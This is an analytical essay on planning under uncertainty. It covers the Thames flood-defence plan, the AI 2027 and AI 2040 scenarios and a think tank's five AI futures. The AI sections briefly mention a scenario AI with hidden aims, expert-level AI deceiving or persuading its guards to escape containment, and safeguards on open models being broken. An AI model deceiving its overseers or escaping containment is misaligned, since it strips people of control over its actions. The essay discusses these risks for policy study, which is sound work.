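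These results provide little evidence about whether assumption-based planning produces better plans. The British analysts worked alone for a morning or an afternoon on a puzzle with a calculable answer, whereas Dewar's planners worked in teams for months and had to ask whether an assumption could plausibly fail, which does not require a precise probability. But planners would probably also have difficulty following the steps. If analysts depart from a short procedure straight after training, an organisation may well skip parts of a longer one, especially the laborious hedging step.

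### The premortem

The premortem resembles assumption-based planning more closely, because it begins with a plan. Team members imagine that the plan has already failed, and each writes down reasons why before the group discusses them. This lets people voice doubts that might otherwise seem disloyal. Reluctance to voice such doubts was part of the problem before the invasion of Iraq.

The psychologist Gary Klein popularised the technique in a 2007 article in Harvard Business Review. He wrote that imagining an event as having already happened makes people 30% better at correctly identifying the reasons for it, and cited a 1989 study by Deborah Mitchell, Edward Russo and Nancy Pennington. But that study counted and classified the reasons people gave, and did not test whether the reasons were correct. It also found that people gave more reasons when told the event was certain, whether it lay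 in the past or the future.

In 2010 Beth Veinott, Klein and Sterling Wiggins tested the premortem by asking 178 people to evaluate a university's plan for a flu epidemic. Some did a premortem, while others criticised the plan, listed its pros and cons, listed only its cons, or served as a control group. The premortem reduced people's confidence in the plan more than the other methods did. This is useful if planners are usually overconfident, but the experiment didn't measure how well the plan would have worked. The participants also didn't have to persuade a commander to give up troops or delay an operation, whereas the red team in Kuwait imagined the failure fairly accurately but could not get the plan changed.

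## Thames flood defences: a plan with signposts

Since 2012, the Environment Agency, which manages flood risk in England, has had a plan for the Thames estuary with signposts and an agreed rule for changing it. The plan, Thames Estuary 2100, covers the tidal river from west London to the North Sea. The planners of the Iraq invasion wrote down their main assumptions, but apparently had no signposts or agreed rule for changing their plan. According to its *Taking an adaptive approach*, the Environment Agency checks the estuary every five years and updates the plan every ten. It also publishes the results, so outsiders can compare what it expected with what happened.

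Several later methods for planning under deep uncertainty developed from assumption-based planning. In robust decision making, which Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and others developed at RAND, analysts run a proposed policy through thousands of simulated futures, find the conditions in which it fails, and look for ways to improve it. In dynamic adaptive policy pathways, developed mainly by Dutch researchers, planners map out sequences of measures and the conditions for switching between them. The Thames plan is an early example of this approach. The agency calls the plan's signposts "indicators of change".

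### How the plan works

The Thames Barrier is a row of steel gates across the river at Woolwich, in east London. The walls upstream are high enough for ordinary high tides but not for storm tides, which occur when a storm in the North Sea pushes extra water into the estuary. Staff close the gates to keep storm tides out of central London. The barrier does not protect places downstream, so the walls there must be higher.

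A rising sea therefore causes two problems. Storm tides will eventually become too high for the downstream walls and the barrier. Ordinary tides will come closer to the top of the upstream walls, so staff will have to close the gates more often. The agency wants to keep closures to an average of 50 a year, because more would leave too little time for maintenance. Higher upstream walls would let staff leave the gates open on more tides.

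The original plan assumed that the sea would rise 90 cm by 2100, but its designers wanted it to be adaptable to a rise of as much as 2.7 metres. Under the plan, owners raise the walls in stages, and around the middle of the sequence the Environment Agency improves the barrier or builds a new one further downstream. The agency's *Managing future flood risk and Thames Barrier* lists seven options for that step. One would add storage areas for flood water so that the upgrade could happen later. The most expensive is a barrier with a second set of gates, and locks to let ships through while the gates are closed. The agency can't justify that expense on current projections, but expects to need such a barrier by 2120 whichever option it chooses first.

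When projections of sea level rise change, the required wall heights stay the same and only the deadlines move. The agency brings the deadlines forward if it expects the sea to rise faster, and can delay them if it expects a slower rise. If the projections rise a great deal, it can switch to a different sequence of measures.

The Environment Agency follows ten indicators, including sea level, river flows, the condition of the defences and the number of barrier closures. It uses some of them to check the plan's assumptions directly. One assumption is that forecasts of high tides will be accurate to within 20 cm by 2040, because less accurate forecasts lead staff to close the gates unnecessarily. The agency's ten-year monitoring review, *Thames Estuary 2100* (2021), found that almost all recent forecasts had met this standard. If some still miss it in 2040, owners may have to raise the upstream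 walls sooner.

The plan also contains shaping and hedging actions, though the agency doesn't use those terms. The agency intends to stop closing the barrier for smaller river floods in west London by 2035, which would keep the number of closures down. This will increase flood risk in parts of that area, so the agency has promised to work with residents on other protection. As a hedge, it wants to secure land for all barrier options until it chooses one.

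### Working out when to decide

The latest safe date for a decision is D = N − L, where N is the date when people need the protection and L is the lead time, the years required to plan and build it. Dewar's team used the same subtraction to time shaping actions.

Suppose, using invented figures, that a town must raise its sea wall by the time the water has risen another 30 cm, and that planning and building take 15 years. If the sea rises 6 mm a year, the town will need the higher wall in 50 years and must decide within 35. If the sea rises 10 mm a year, it will need the wall in 30 years and must decide within 15. Both dates come 20 years sooner, which cuts the time left to decide by more than half.

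A better measurement can also change the date. If surveyors find that today's water is 6 cm higher than they thought, only 24 cm of the margin remains. At 6 mm a year, the town will need its wall in 40 years instead of 50.

The original plan for the Thames Barrier set a decision date of 2050 for an option that had to be working by 2070, which implies a lead time of 20 years. In 2023 the agency moved the decision to 2040 because it had concluded that planning and approval would take longer. It kept the 2070 deadline, so L rose to 30 years while N stayed the same.

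Reviewing the evidence only every five years adds a further delay, because evidence that appears just after one review may have to wait for the next. Evidence that could change a 2040 decision should therefore ideally be available by 2035.

With lead times this long, measurements of sea level may come too late. In the highest official projection the agency uses, the sea at Southend, near the mouth of the estuary, rises 1.15 metres between 1990 and 2100. From 1990 to 2018 it rose about 3.6 mm a year, or roughly 10 cm in total. To reach the projected level, it would have to rise by an average of almost 13 mm a year for the rest of the century. Tide gauges cannot show today whether the rise will speed up that much, so even with excellent signposts, the agency has to rely on climate projections for its largest decisions.

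### What the reviews changed

The first apparent warning came soon after the plan began, in the very wet winter of 2013–14, when staff closed the barrier far more often than ever before. Carbon Brief's *Thames Barrier’s extraordinary year prompts government to reconsider long term flood plans* (2014) reported that the agency had exceeded its limit of 50 closures for the first time, and that Boris Johnson, then mayor of London, wanted a review of the city's flood defences. The agency's final count for the year was 50. Because the limit is an average over many years, one such winter did not breach it.

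Of the 43 closures up to 18 February, 38 were for river flooding and five for tides, according to Carbon Brief. In its five-year review, the Environment Agency judged that the winter was not part of an existing trend and left every deadline unchanged. This seems to have been a sensible reading of a noisy signpost, since the next-highest total for any year up to mid-2020 was 24 and most years had five closures or fewer.

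The ten-year review led to larger changes. The table combines the original deadlines with those in the Environment Agency's *Major updates to Thames Estuary 2100 from 2012 to 2023* and its current guidance.

| Step | Original deadline | Deadline since 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Raise downstream walls, first stage | 2040 | 2040 |
| Choose an option for the barrier | 2050 | 2040 |
| Raise upstream walls, first stage | 2065 | 2050 |
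| Have the barrier option working and raise downstream walls again | 2070 | 2070 |
| Raise upstream walls, second stage | 2100 | 2090 |

The first downstream deadline did not move, but it became harder to meet because the agency now expects planning for that work to take 10 to 15 years instead of five. If planning had started when the update appeared in April 2023, it would finish between 2033 and 2038, leaving only two to seven years for construction.

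### Why the upstream deadline moved

Deadlines for the upstream walls depend on when the barrier will reach an average of 50 closures a year. The agency originally estimated this from the expected rise in ordinary high tides. In 2021 and 2022 it worked with Ivan Haigh of the University of Southampton on a better model, which simulates many combinations of sea level, tides, storms, river flow and forecasting errors. Brand and Haigh's *Thames Barrier future closure numbers tool* credits this model with the move from 2065 to 2050, which it says reflected new climate data and natural tidal cycles that make closures more frequent in some years. The most important cycle lasts 18.6 years and comes from a slow change in the Moon's orbit.

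The signposts gave much less reason to move the deadline. Climate London's *Tackling tidal flood risk* (2023) reports that the sea was rising at about the rate the original plan expected. It attributes the earlier upstream deadline to more frequent use of the barrier, but the agency's 2021 review had found no statistically significant increase in closures, so the increase was mainly a prediction. *Rapid Acceleration in the Number of Closures of Storm Surge Barriers* (Haigh, D'Arcy and colleagues, 2024) predicts that closures will rise quickly, mainly because of sea-level rise.

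The agency therefore changed its plan in response to new science, at a scheduled review. An ordinary flood plan might have changed in much the same way. If a new climate projection counts as a signpost because the agency promises to watch for them, then any organisation that updates its forecasts every ten years is using signposts too.

The pathways approach probably made the change easier. The agency had already agreed how many closures were too many and what to do about them, so it could turn a new estimate of closures into a new deadline without redesigning the plan. The deadline still didn't move until 2023, five years after the Met Office published the new climate projections in 2018. That delay matters little for walls that were not due until 2065.

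So far the agency has mostly changed dates in its plan. The walls still have to be raised, and the full plan for raising them is not due until 2030. The Environment Agency's *Funding Thames Estuary 2100* estimates that the whole programme will cost £16.2 billion up to 2100, about 50% more than was estimated in 2012. It attributes the increase partly to inflation and partly to defences wearing out faster than expected.

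The reviews did detect that wear. In 2021, 97.5% of the fixed defences met their target condition, down from 98.6% at the previous review and below the target of 98%. This is a better example of a working signpost than the upstream deadline, because a measurement fell below a level set in advance.

### A possible surprise in 2026

In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that the barrier might need replacing between 2050 and 2060, up to twenty years earlier than planned. The story, summarised by the Greenwich Wire (2026), relied on senior agency officials, who said that staff were using the gates more often than expected. Rosanes, in *London flood insurance rests on a barrier that may fail sooner*, adds that the structure was deteriorating faster as a result. The agency itself said only that it was assessing options for upgrading or replacing the barrier, and it did not announce a new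 deadline.

If the officials are right, the decision is urgent, because a new barrier could take up to 30 years to build, according to the Financial Times.

| Replacement needed by | Decision date if it takes 20 years | Decision date if it takes 30 years |
|---|---|---|
| 2050 | 2030 | 2020 |
| 2060 | 2040 | 2030 |
| 2070 | 2050 | 2040 |

If the agency decides in 2040, as it currently plans, a replacement could be ready by 2060 only if the work took no more than 20 years. For a replacement in 2050 that took 30 years, the agency should have decided in 2020, before it published its ten-year monitoring review. The history of the existing barrier suggests that 30 years is plausible. The flood that led to it happened in 1953, officials chose the site in the late 1960s, work began in 1974 and the Queen opened it in 1984.

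The Financial Times also reported that closures would reach 50 a year by 2035. If that is an average, owners would have to raise the upstream walls 15 years before the new deadline. The figure could instead be for a year near the peak of the tidal cycle, or include continued closures for river floods.

Cost would also be a problem, because a new barrier would reportedly cost at least £20 billion, more than the agency's 2023 estimate for the entire programme to 2100, including the barrier. The land intended as a hedge may also be ready too late. The agency aims to have it ready by 2050, but would need it years earlier if a new barrier had to be working by then.

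This would be the plan's first serious surprise, mainly one of timing. The agency had expected rising storm tides to make the barrier inadequate in about 2070, but the gates might wear out first. Its indicators include barrier closures and reliability, and in 2021 it still rated the main barriers' reliability as high. The plan hasn't been tested by a sudden acceleration in sea-level rise or a disastrous storm, so nobody knows how well it would work in either case.

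### Why the Thames suits this method

The sea rises slowly, so a planner can miss one review and still act at the next. The Environment Agency published its updated plan a year after the 2022 target date. It had expected to do its 15-year review in 2025 but added the summary to *Thames Estuary 2100 (TE2100)* (2023) only in August 2026. Such delays do little harm when the lead time is 30 years, but they could be disastrous in AI, where a warning may come only weeks before the danger.

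The most important indicators are also easy to measure. Sea-level records at Southend go back to 1911, and anybody can count how often the gates close. The agency therefore doesn't have to settle what to count before it discusses what the numbers mean. Its limit of 50 closures has a practical basis, because engineers know roughly how much time they need for maintenance.

One agency monitors the estuary, runs the barrier and revises the plan, so a warning does not have to pass between rival organisations before anyone can change a deadline. But the agency maintains only 12% of the fixed defences, or 39% by length. Councils, companies and other landowners maintain the rest and will have to do much of the work.

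Stable law helps with this. Under an 1879 Act, the agency can maintain a neglected flood wall in London to the required level and charge the owner. It has no such express power further down the estuary, but it can ask owners there to contribute to the cost.

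## AI 2027 and AI 2040: policy built on a detailed scenario

The Environment Agency can plan for flooding on the Thames because it has more than a century of tide records and engineers understand how floods happen, but nobody has comparable records of AI systems taking over AI research. The AI Futures Project, an American non-profit, instead writes out one possible future in detail, a few months at a time. Its work is the best case so far for planning from a specific scenario, because the project attaches dates and figures to what it expects and then publishes its mistakes.

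People use a scenario like this to forecast events, to test whether a policy would work, or to persuade others to act. It may serve one purpose well and another badly. A scenario that turns out wrong can still expose a fault in a policy, and a gripping one can persuade people of something false.

### How the team wrote AI 2027

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes how AI might develop from mid-2025 onwards. Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author, left OpenAI in 2024. In 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT appeared, he wrote a shorter scenario that got many things wrong but correctly anticipated $100 million training runs and American controls on chip exports.

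The team wrote about the period up to mid-2025, then the next period, and so on until they reached an ending. They then threw the draft away and started again. They drew on comments from more than 100 people and on about 25 tabletop exercises, in which participants play governments and companies pursuing their own interests. Scott Alexander, a popular blogger, rewrote the result in a livelier style.

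The story follows an imaginary American company, OpenBrain, that uses AI to speed up its own research. Its AI agents are unreliable in 2025 but automate much of its coding early in 2026. In mid-2026 the Chinese government brings the country's AI projects together. In 2027 OpenBrain goes from fully automated coding to superintelligence, meaning AI much better than the best humans at almost every intellectual task. OpenBrain suspects that its best system has aims of its own, while a Chinese rival is only two months behind. The story then splits into a "race" ending and a "slowdown" ending.

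The authors considered 2027 the most likely single year for these events, but their medians, the dates by which they gave the events even odds of happening, were later. Kokotajlo's median had moved to 2028 before publication, according to *Introducing AI 2027* on Alexander's blog, Astral Codex Ten. Alexander suggested reading the story as a fast scenario, at about the 80th percentile for speed.

### What came true

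*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (AI Futures Project, 2026) estimates that progress on measurable predictions had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace. At that speed, a year of the scenario takes about eighteen months. The mean of all 15 predictions is 75%, but seven of them concern computing power, so the 65% estimate averages by category to keep that subject from dominating.

The AI Futures Project raised the estimate to between 70% and 90% in its *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), published in August. The table combines its grades with a revenue comparison from Todd's *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026).

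| Prediction in the story | What happened |
|---|---|
| AI scores 85% on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, by mid-2025 | The best score was 74.5% |
| The leading company's annual revenue reaches $18 billion in 2025 | OpenAI's reached about $20 billion |
| The leading company is worth $500 billion in June 2025 | OpenAI was worth that in October |
| The leader is 3 to 9 months ahead of its rivals in late 2025 | The lead was 0 to 2 months |
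| AI automates much coding work early in 2026 | The authors judged this very accurate |
| China merges its AI projects in mid-2026 | The authors saw no sign of it by August |
| The leader can keep out major criminal hackers by mid-2026 | The authors thought no company had earned that rating |
| The leading company's annual revenue reaches $38 billion in September 2026 | Anthropic's was about $65 billion |

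Todd ranked AI 2027 among the most accurate forecasts, and found that almost everyone, including experienced forecasters, had expected slower progress than occurred. But his overall estimate of 70–90% came from the authors, so his revenue comparison is better independent evidence.

A review on Second Thoughts gave less weight to the original 65%, because most of that figure came from measures such as benchmark scores and data-centre construction, which are weak indicators of how useful AI is in practice. The forecasters themselves estimated that AI's speed-up of AI research, which drives the whole plot, was only 17% of what they had predicted. One of them replied that revenue had since overtaken the scenario's figures, which suggests that customers were finding the systems useful.

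Some of the successful predictions were easy to make. The authors admit that a passage about how companies train their models was already true when they published it. The predictions that matter most for policy, about superintelligence and loss of control, concern 2027 and later, so a good record for 2025 and 2026 supports them only indirectly.

### A date that kept moving

The authors later replaced their forecasting model and began tracking several milestones. They define an automated coder as AI that a leading company would keep even if it had to dismiss all its human software engineers to do so. A superhuman AI researcher is a more advanced system that a company would rather use alone than rely on a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI.

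The new model, described in the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), predicted full coding automation three to five years later than the old one had. Kokotajlo's median forecast was then late 2029. By April 2026 he had moved it to mid-2028, according to the project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

Suppose a government needs two years to develop inspection technology for an AI treaty and wants it ready when one of these milestones arrives. The table subtracts those two years from each forecast date, the same calculation that gave the decision dates for the Thames Barrier.

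| When the authors made the forecast | Forecast | Latest start for a two-year programme |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Full coding automation in March 2027, in the story | March 2025 |
| About January 2026 | Automated coder in late 2029 (Kokotajlo's median) | Late 2027 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder in mid-2028 (Kokotajlo's median) | Mid-2026 |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher by the end of 2028 (Kokotajlo's median) | End of 2026 |
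| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher likely during 2027 (all the authors) | During 2025 |

A government that read AI 2027 the day it came out was already a month late to start the programme. If in January 2026 it had postponed the programme to late 2027, it would have learned three months later that it should begin that summer. By November it would have been at least eleven months late. The authors were right to change their minds as evidence came in, but a legislature can't reschedule a programme every quarter.

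The dates move so much because small differences in the inputs have large effects. In August the authors described a simple way to estimate when an automated coder will arrive. Let u be the factor by which AI currently speeds up coding, U the factor at which coding is fully automated, and d the time in which u − 1 doubles. The waiting time is then

d × log₂((U − 1) / (u − 1)).

Kokotajlo estimated a current speed-up of 2, a final one of 20 and a doubling time of five months. This gives 4.25 doublings, or 21 months, so the automated coder arrives in about May 2028. Anthropic's staff had reported a speed-up of 4 in an internal survey, which would bring the date forward to September 2027. Kokotajlo thought 1.04 was roughly the lowest plausible figure, which would delay it until spring 2030. Nobody has reliably measured the current speed-up, and varying it from 1.04 to 4 moves the date by more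 than two and a half years.

In November, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, estimated that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as it had historically, and guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. From this, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated that the use of AI alone made progress 1.7 times as fast, which put this part of the story five months ahead of schedule. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had given this less than a 4% chance. They now also see a 35–65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

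In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) argues that they overreacted. METR studied AI research, and a system that excels at it might still lack the data to master other work. Anthropic probably also gave its researchers more computing power for experiments, which would account for part of the acceleration. He also doubts the staff's reports about their own productivity. He calculates that if AI really made each researcher seven times faster, Anthropic would rather lose 98% of its researchers than its best models.

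These are good reasons to doubt that AI caused most of the acceleration, but weaker reasons to doubt that progress sped up. One of the extrapolations assumes only that the recent pace continues, without any further boost from automation, and still yields a superhuman AI researcher by about the end of 2027. The step from there to superintelligence is more speculative, and METR's report provides little evidence about it.

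The disagreement is a reason for planners not to choose a date. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He in effect asks for a robust option, arguing that a plan is bad if it needs more time than 2027 allows or if it has no fallback should the crucial events come later.

### Running a policy through a story

The AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy*, from October 2025, argues that a scenario doesn't need a reliable date to show that a policy would fail. It challenges anyone with a proposal to write a plausible story in which the proposal makes the world better, and to keep asking what happens next.

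Some proposals turn out to have little substance. Supporters of "democratic, multinational development" of advanced AI may have no idea who would vote on what. People who recommend "beating China" seldom explain what to do with the lead, which would last perhaps a year before China caught up. Retraining displaced workers has helped after earlier waves of automation, but in a scenario where AI can do all office work and then learns to control robots, workers may retrain for jobs that soon disappear too.

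Writing a story also forces the writer to consider what everybody else wants. Two countries that sign a treaty to slow down will both have reasons to cheat, so the authors recommend asking whether anyone in the story is passing up an obvious advantage. One reader objected that political leaders often act from pride or on a whim. The authors accept that people don't always follow their interests, but want the writer to give a reason whenever a character doesn't.

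Their best example comes from drafting their next scenario, in which they wanted the United States and China to agree to pause AI development before either had fully automated coding. They realised that neither country could check whether the other was complying, because much of the necessary technology did not exist. They therefore added an earlier crash programme to develop it, modelled on Operation Warp Speed, the American effort to produce COVID-19 vaccines. The discovery changed what they recommend governments do now.

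Someone using Dewar's method might have found the same gap by asking what must be true for a treaty to hold. But a story has to put events in order, so the authors could see both that the technology was missing and that work on it had to begin before the negotiations. Like Dewar's account of the Army's doctrine, this example comes from people who promote the method, and nobody has tested whether governments that write such stories make better policy.

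The result also depends on the scenario chosen. The authors argue that making AI companies legally liable for harm would do little in AI 2027, where OpenBrain and its Chinese rival are weeks from superintelligence and no court could act in time. Someone who worries mainly about criminals misusing AI would write a different scenario, in which liability might work well. The authors accept this, and compare a scenario to the blueprint a builder submits with a bid, which lets the client reject unrealistic plans but is not enough to win the contract.

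### AI 2040, a plan written as a story

In July 2026, the AI Futures Project published the scenario it had been drafting, *AI 2040*, subtitled "Plan A". *AI 2040* describes what the group thinks governments should do to avoid the outcomes it had predicted in *AI 2027*, which it summarises as extinction or an irreversible concentration of power. In the scenario, superintelligence would arrive in 2030 without intervention, but the American and Chinese governments delay it until 2040.

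Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) explains how the plan would work. Alexander, who contributed some of the writing, is sympathetic to it. In the scenario, an American president proposes joint regulation after several alarming incidents in the late 2020s, and China accepts. Each country sends auditors to the other's chip factories. They trace existing chips through sales records and move them to licensed data centres that both sides can inspect.

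Both governments also require AI companies to publish their research. Cotra (2026), in *Total research transparency would be nice*, calls this central to the plan because it lets each country see what the other is doing and ask for a ban on anything that looks dangerous.

In the early 2030s the two governments gradually raise the permitted level of AI, at the same rate in both countries. They stop in the mid-2030s, at systems about as capable as the best human experts. Companies keep these systems in guarded data centres and use them to work out how to make more powerful AI trustworthy. Life would still change quickly. In the interview *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Kokotajlo discusses an economy that roughly doubles every year, with only 8% of Americans in paid work by the mid-2030s.

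### What Plan A depends on

AI 2040 has supplements on its assumptions, on secret AI projects and on how the deal might decline, so it examines its assumptions more than the planners of the Iraq invasion examined theirs. The table lists the assumptions in AI 2040 that seem most important.

| What must hold | Why it might | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| American leaders act early and wisely | The authors assume this for the sake of the story | Leaders treat AI and China as separate issues, or take over the AI companies |
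| China agrees | It has similar fears, and an enforced tie would help the country that is behind | It expects to catch up, or distrusts the inspections |
| Inspectors find about 98.5% of existing chips | Most are in enormous data centres that are hard to hide | A secret project has more chips than expected |
| The deal lasts until about 2040 | The two countries try to finish what they need within a decade or two | Relations break down over something else |
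| Dangerous AI continues to need a great deal of hardware | The plan slows research on more efficient methods | A breakthrough lets small groups build it |
| Guards can contain expert-level AI | Other AI systems and people watch it, and its files are too large to smuggle out quickly | It deceives or persuades the people guarding it |

The first assumption is clearly load-bearing and looks very vulnerable. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* tries to have China behave realistically but has America make only good choices. A reader commenting on its announcement said that politicians would first have to accept the project's view of the race with China, and asked why a frightened government would leave the technology in private hands instead of nationalising it. A story can hide assumptions, just as a list can, if its writers all take the same things for granted.

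Past arms agreements give some reason to doubt that the deal would last. Alexander notes that the nuclear agreement with Iran lasted barely two years, while the treaties limiting American and Russian nuclear weapons lasted decades before the last one expired in 2026. The authors calculate that a country secretly using the missing 1.5% of chips would need more than ten years to gain a decisive advantage, so even a deal that China broke from the first day would provide some time. The calculation assumes that methods don't improve greatly.

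Critics disputed that assumption in the online discussion of the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* post. One argued that somebody would probably discover a way to build superintelligence on modest hardware, and that the plan made this more likely by publishing research. He wanted strict limits on who could learn about new methods. Defenders replied that the plan does include serious efforts to slow such research, and that secrecy would make it harder for the public to judge the risks. Another participant pointed out that if only the two governments knew of a very efficient method, each could run it without the other being able to tell. The exchange did not settle whether publication or secrecy carries the more serious risk.

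Timing became a problem within four months. When the team began writing, co-author Thomas Larsen gave even odds that AI research would be fully automated by 2030, the story's default date, according to Timewell's *AI 2040 forecast explained*. In November the team concluded that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027. Alexander estimates that the inspection technology needs one to two years. If work had begun with the November update, the technology would have been ready between November 2027 and November 2028, quite possibly too late.

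The authors responded by calling for an industry-wide pause, followed by an international agreement. This would restore the time the plan needs, but it would also make the plan depend on a new assumption that competing companies will stop before anyone can verify that the others have stopped.

### Detail, probability and anchoring

A long story, like a plan with many assumptions, is unlikely to be right in every part. If it has ten independent steps, each 80% likely, the chance that all ten happen is about 11%. Eli Lifland, one of the authors, accepts this in episode *50* (2026) of the AI safety podcast AXRP, and says the team wanted the story to be as plausible as possible at that level of detail. Vague claims are more likely to be true, but he thinks specific ones are worth working through even when each is improbable.

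The steps in AI 2027 are also not independent, because fast automation of research would make many of them more likely at once. Suppose there is an even chance that automation is fast, and each of the ten steps has a 95% chance if it is fast and a 65% chance if it is slow. Each step still has an 80% chance on average, but the chance that all ten happen rises to about 31%. A policy also seldom depends on all ten steps. If it depends on only three, each with an independent 80% chance, the chance that all three happen is 51%.

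This defence works better for AI 2027 than for Plan A. A forecast that gets seven things out of ten right is still informative, but a treaty may collapse if only seven of its ten necessary conditions are met. AI 2040 partly allows for this by sketching other plans, including Plan S, which aims at a much longer halt.

The AI 2027 team regards anchoring as perhaps the biggest risk of writing a scenario. Readers can fix on one future, as Pentagon planners did with Aspin's two wars. Writers can too, because people tend to judge an event more likely once they have imagined it in detail. The title "AI 2027" seems to have anchored readers to that year. In November 2025 the team added a note to the scenario saying that they did not know when the AI it describes would arrive, and two months later they published a separate post to correct misunderstandings about their dates.

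Their remedy is to write several scenarios with different starting points, and to recommend policies that would also work in other plausible futures. Larsen (2026), in *Plan A*, invites people with rival proposals to write them out in the same detail, partly because abstract plans can hide contradictions. So far the project's two main scenarios differ more in their dates and in how governments behave than in their account of the danger. In both, AI automates AI research, and America and China race each other. A policy that works in both has not been tested against a future where progress stalls or the main harm comes from another source.

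Anchoring is hard to avoid because the vividness that causes it also attracts readers. Alexander defends Plan A as a minimum standard. When a politician proposes a ban on data centres or a job-training scheme, Alexander wants voters to ask whether it would lead to an outcome as good as Plan A's. He also cites Milton Friedman's view that major political change happens in a crisis and favours whoever has a plan ready. The project has gained an audience, and Kokotajlo testified to a Senate subcommittee on 30 September 2026, according to the AI Futures Project's list of posts.

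Much of the detail never reaches that audience. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported the plan on the day of its release and summed up its prescription as "slow everything down". A policymaker who reads only this gets the scenario's conclusion without the assumptions or the doubts, as the hospital board did with its epidemiologist's forecast.

Officials can instead take individual measures from the scenario and check whether each would also help in other futures. The crash programme for inspection technology, for example, would be useful to any later agreement, whether superintelligence is two years away or twenty, and a government could fund it without believing anything else in AI 2040.

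## Preparing governments for several AI futures

The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a European think tank, wrote five AI futures in 2025 and then looked for policies that would help Europe in all of them. CFG's *AI Preparedness* lists the twenty policies it chose. The list resembles Davis's capabilities-based planning because many of the policies are response capabilities, such as defences against automated hacking and government experts who can judge a new model.

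### How CFG chose the futures

CFG's *The future of AI* tells the five stories from 2025 onwards and gives each one two endings.

| Future | What happens | Europe's main problem |
|---|---|---|
| Plateau | Good training data runs out, progress slows and cheap open models spread | Misuse of models that anyone can download |
| Big AI | Capable AI agents spread, but a few companies control them | Dependence on foreign suppliers |
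| Arms Race | The United States and China compete over AI and neglect safety | Pressure to join one side |
| Diplomacy | A serious incident, or strong evidence of danger, leads governments to negotiate limits | Making an agreement that countries can check |
| Takeoff | AI systems automate AI research and progress becomes extremely fast | Keeping any control over events |

To build these stories, CFG began with 25 uncertain developments that could change major decisions. It kept nine that it considered reasonably independent of one another and turned each into a yes-or-no question. One is whether AI agents can make AI research at least three times faster. Another is whether at least twenty countries or regions, including the United States, China and the EU, have signed a binding agreement to restrict powerful models.

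Nine such questions have 2⁹ = 512 combinations of answers. The team looked at the answers in pairs and triplets, discarded combinations that seemed inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant, and grouped the rest into about ten stories. Each of these judgements matters a great deal, because ruling out a single pair of answers removes 128 of the 512 combinations, or a quarter.

Two of CFG's exclusions are open to question. CFG dropped arms races that begin before AI can automate research, reasoning that governments would not yet treat AI as a security priority. But a government might start racing because it expects automation, well before anyone achieves it. CFG also left out futures in which powerful open models exist and nobody misuses them on a large scale, which it considered plausible but less relevant to policy. Leaving them out makes any measure against misuse look useful in a larger share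 of the futures than it otherwise would.

Twenty outside experts commented on the drafts, and some of their comments changed the stories. For example, Arms Race originally led to open conflict, and now has a second ending in which the rivals settle into a long standoff. The experts included Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, two of the people behind *AI 2027*, so agreement between the two projects is weaker evidence than it might seem.

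CFG stopped updating the stories in April 2025 and gave them no probabilities. In Plateau, progress levels off by late 2026, but the jump in ARC-AGI-3 scores that year shows that events have not followed this timetable. Progress could still slow later, so the story remains a fair test for a policy.

### Three options in five futures

The team started with more than forty policy options, drawn mainly from its own earlier research. Seven CFG staff members scored each option from 1 to 3 for urgency, political feasibility and difficulty. They also judged which futures it would help in and whether it could do harm in any, and each chose a top ten. CFG kept the twenty that did well across the futures, giving extra weight to the scorers' confidence and their top-ten votes.

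The table follows three of the six options that CFG's scorecards rate most urgent.

| Future | Hire AI experts into government | Fund research to make open models harder to misuse | Create zones where companies can build data centres quickly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plateau | Valuable, though less is at stake | Critical | Valuable |
| Big AI | Important | Less urgent | Essential |
| Arms Race | Essential | Essential | Critical |
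| Diplomacy | Vital | Helps countries cooperate on safety | Important |
| Takeoff | Essential | Highly valuable | Critical |

Hiring experts is useful across the widest range of futures, because a government needs people who understand AI whether it is regulating a monopoly, negotiating a treaty or deciding if a warning is real. CFG describes a Dutch government advisory report on AI that took three and a half years to write, ran to 500 pages and did not mention large language models. Experts are also hard to hire quickly, since a security clearance alone can take six to eighteen months.

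The second option could fail badly in Plateau, the future where CFG calls it critical. In one of that story's endings, an American company called OmniAI develops safeguards meant to survive retraining by outsiders. They work at first, so the company releases its model for anyone to download, and governments see no need to intervene. In December 2027 a group of researchers breaks the safeguards. Uncensored copies spread, nobody can recall them, and criminals use them to attack shops, transport networks and local governments. Research that produces safeguards that almost work could therefore do more damage than research that plainly fails, because it encourages companies to release models they would otherwise have withheld. CFG acknowledges that reliable safeguards for open models may be impossible, but doesn't mention this danger in its rating for Plateau.

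CFG wants the data-centre zones because Europe hosts only about 5% of the world's AI computing power and permits can take more than four years. In Diplomacy, however, treaty inspectors would have to check every new site, and *AI 2040: Plan A* depends on inspectors finding nearly all the world's AI chips. In Takeoff, extra computing power could speed up the process that governments are struggling to control. CFG counts more computing power as a benefit in all five futures because it is assessing what would strengthen Europe's position, but the zones might score much lower in an assessment of what would make the world safer.

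In its twenty ratings, CFG never describes an option as harmful in any future. Its least favourable comments are along the lines of "less relevant" and "moderate value". Yet the scoring method did allow for harm, and the team flagged any option if at least three of the seven scorers saw serious drawbacks in particular futures or thought its value depended heavily on which future arrived. Publishing those objections beside the ratings would have made the study much more useful, because planners who want a robust option need to know how it could go wrong.

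CFG warns that its scores are only indicative, with good reason. The people who scored the options work for the organisation that wrote the futures. The six options listed as very urgent in the report's conclusion also differ from the six on its scorecards. Semiconductor policy and simpler digital regulation replace hiring experts and research on open models.

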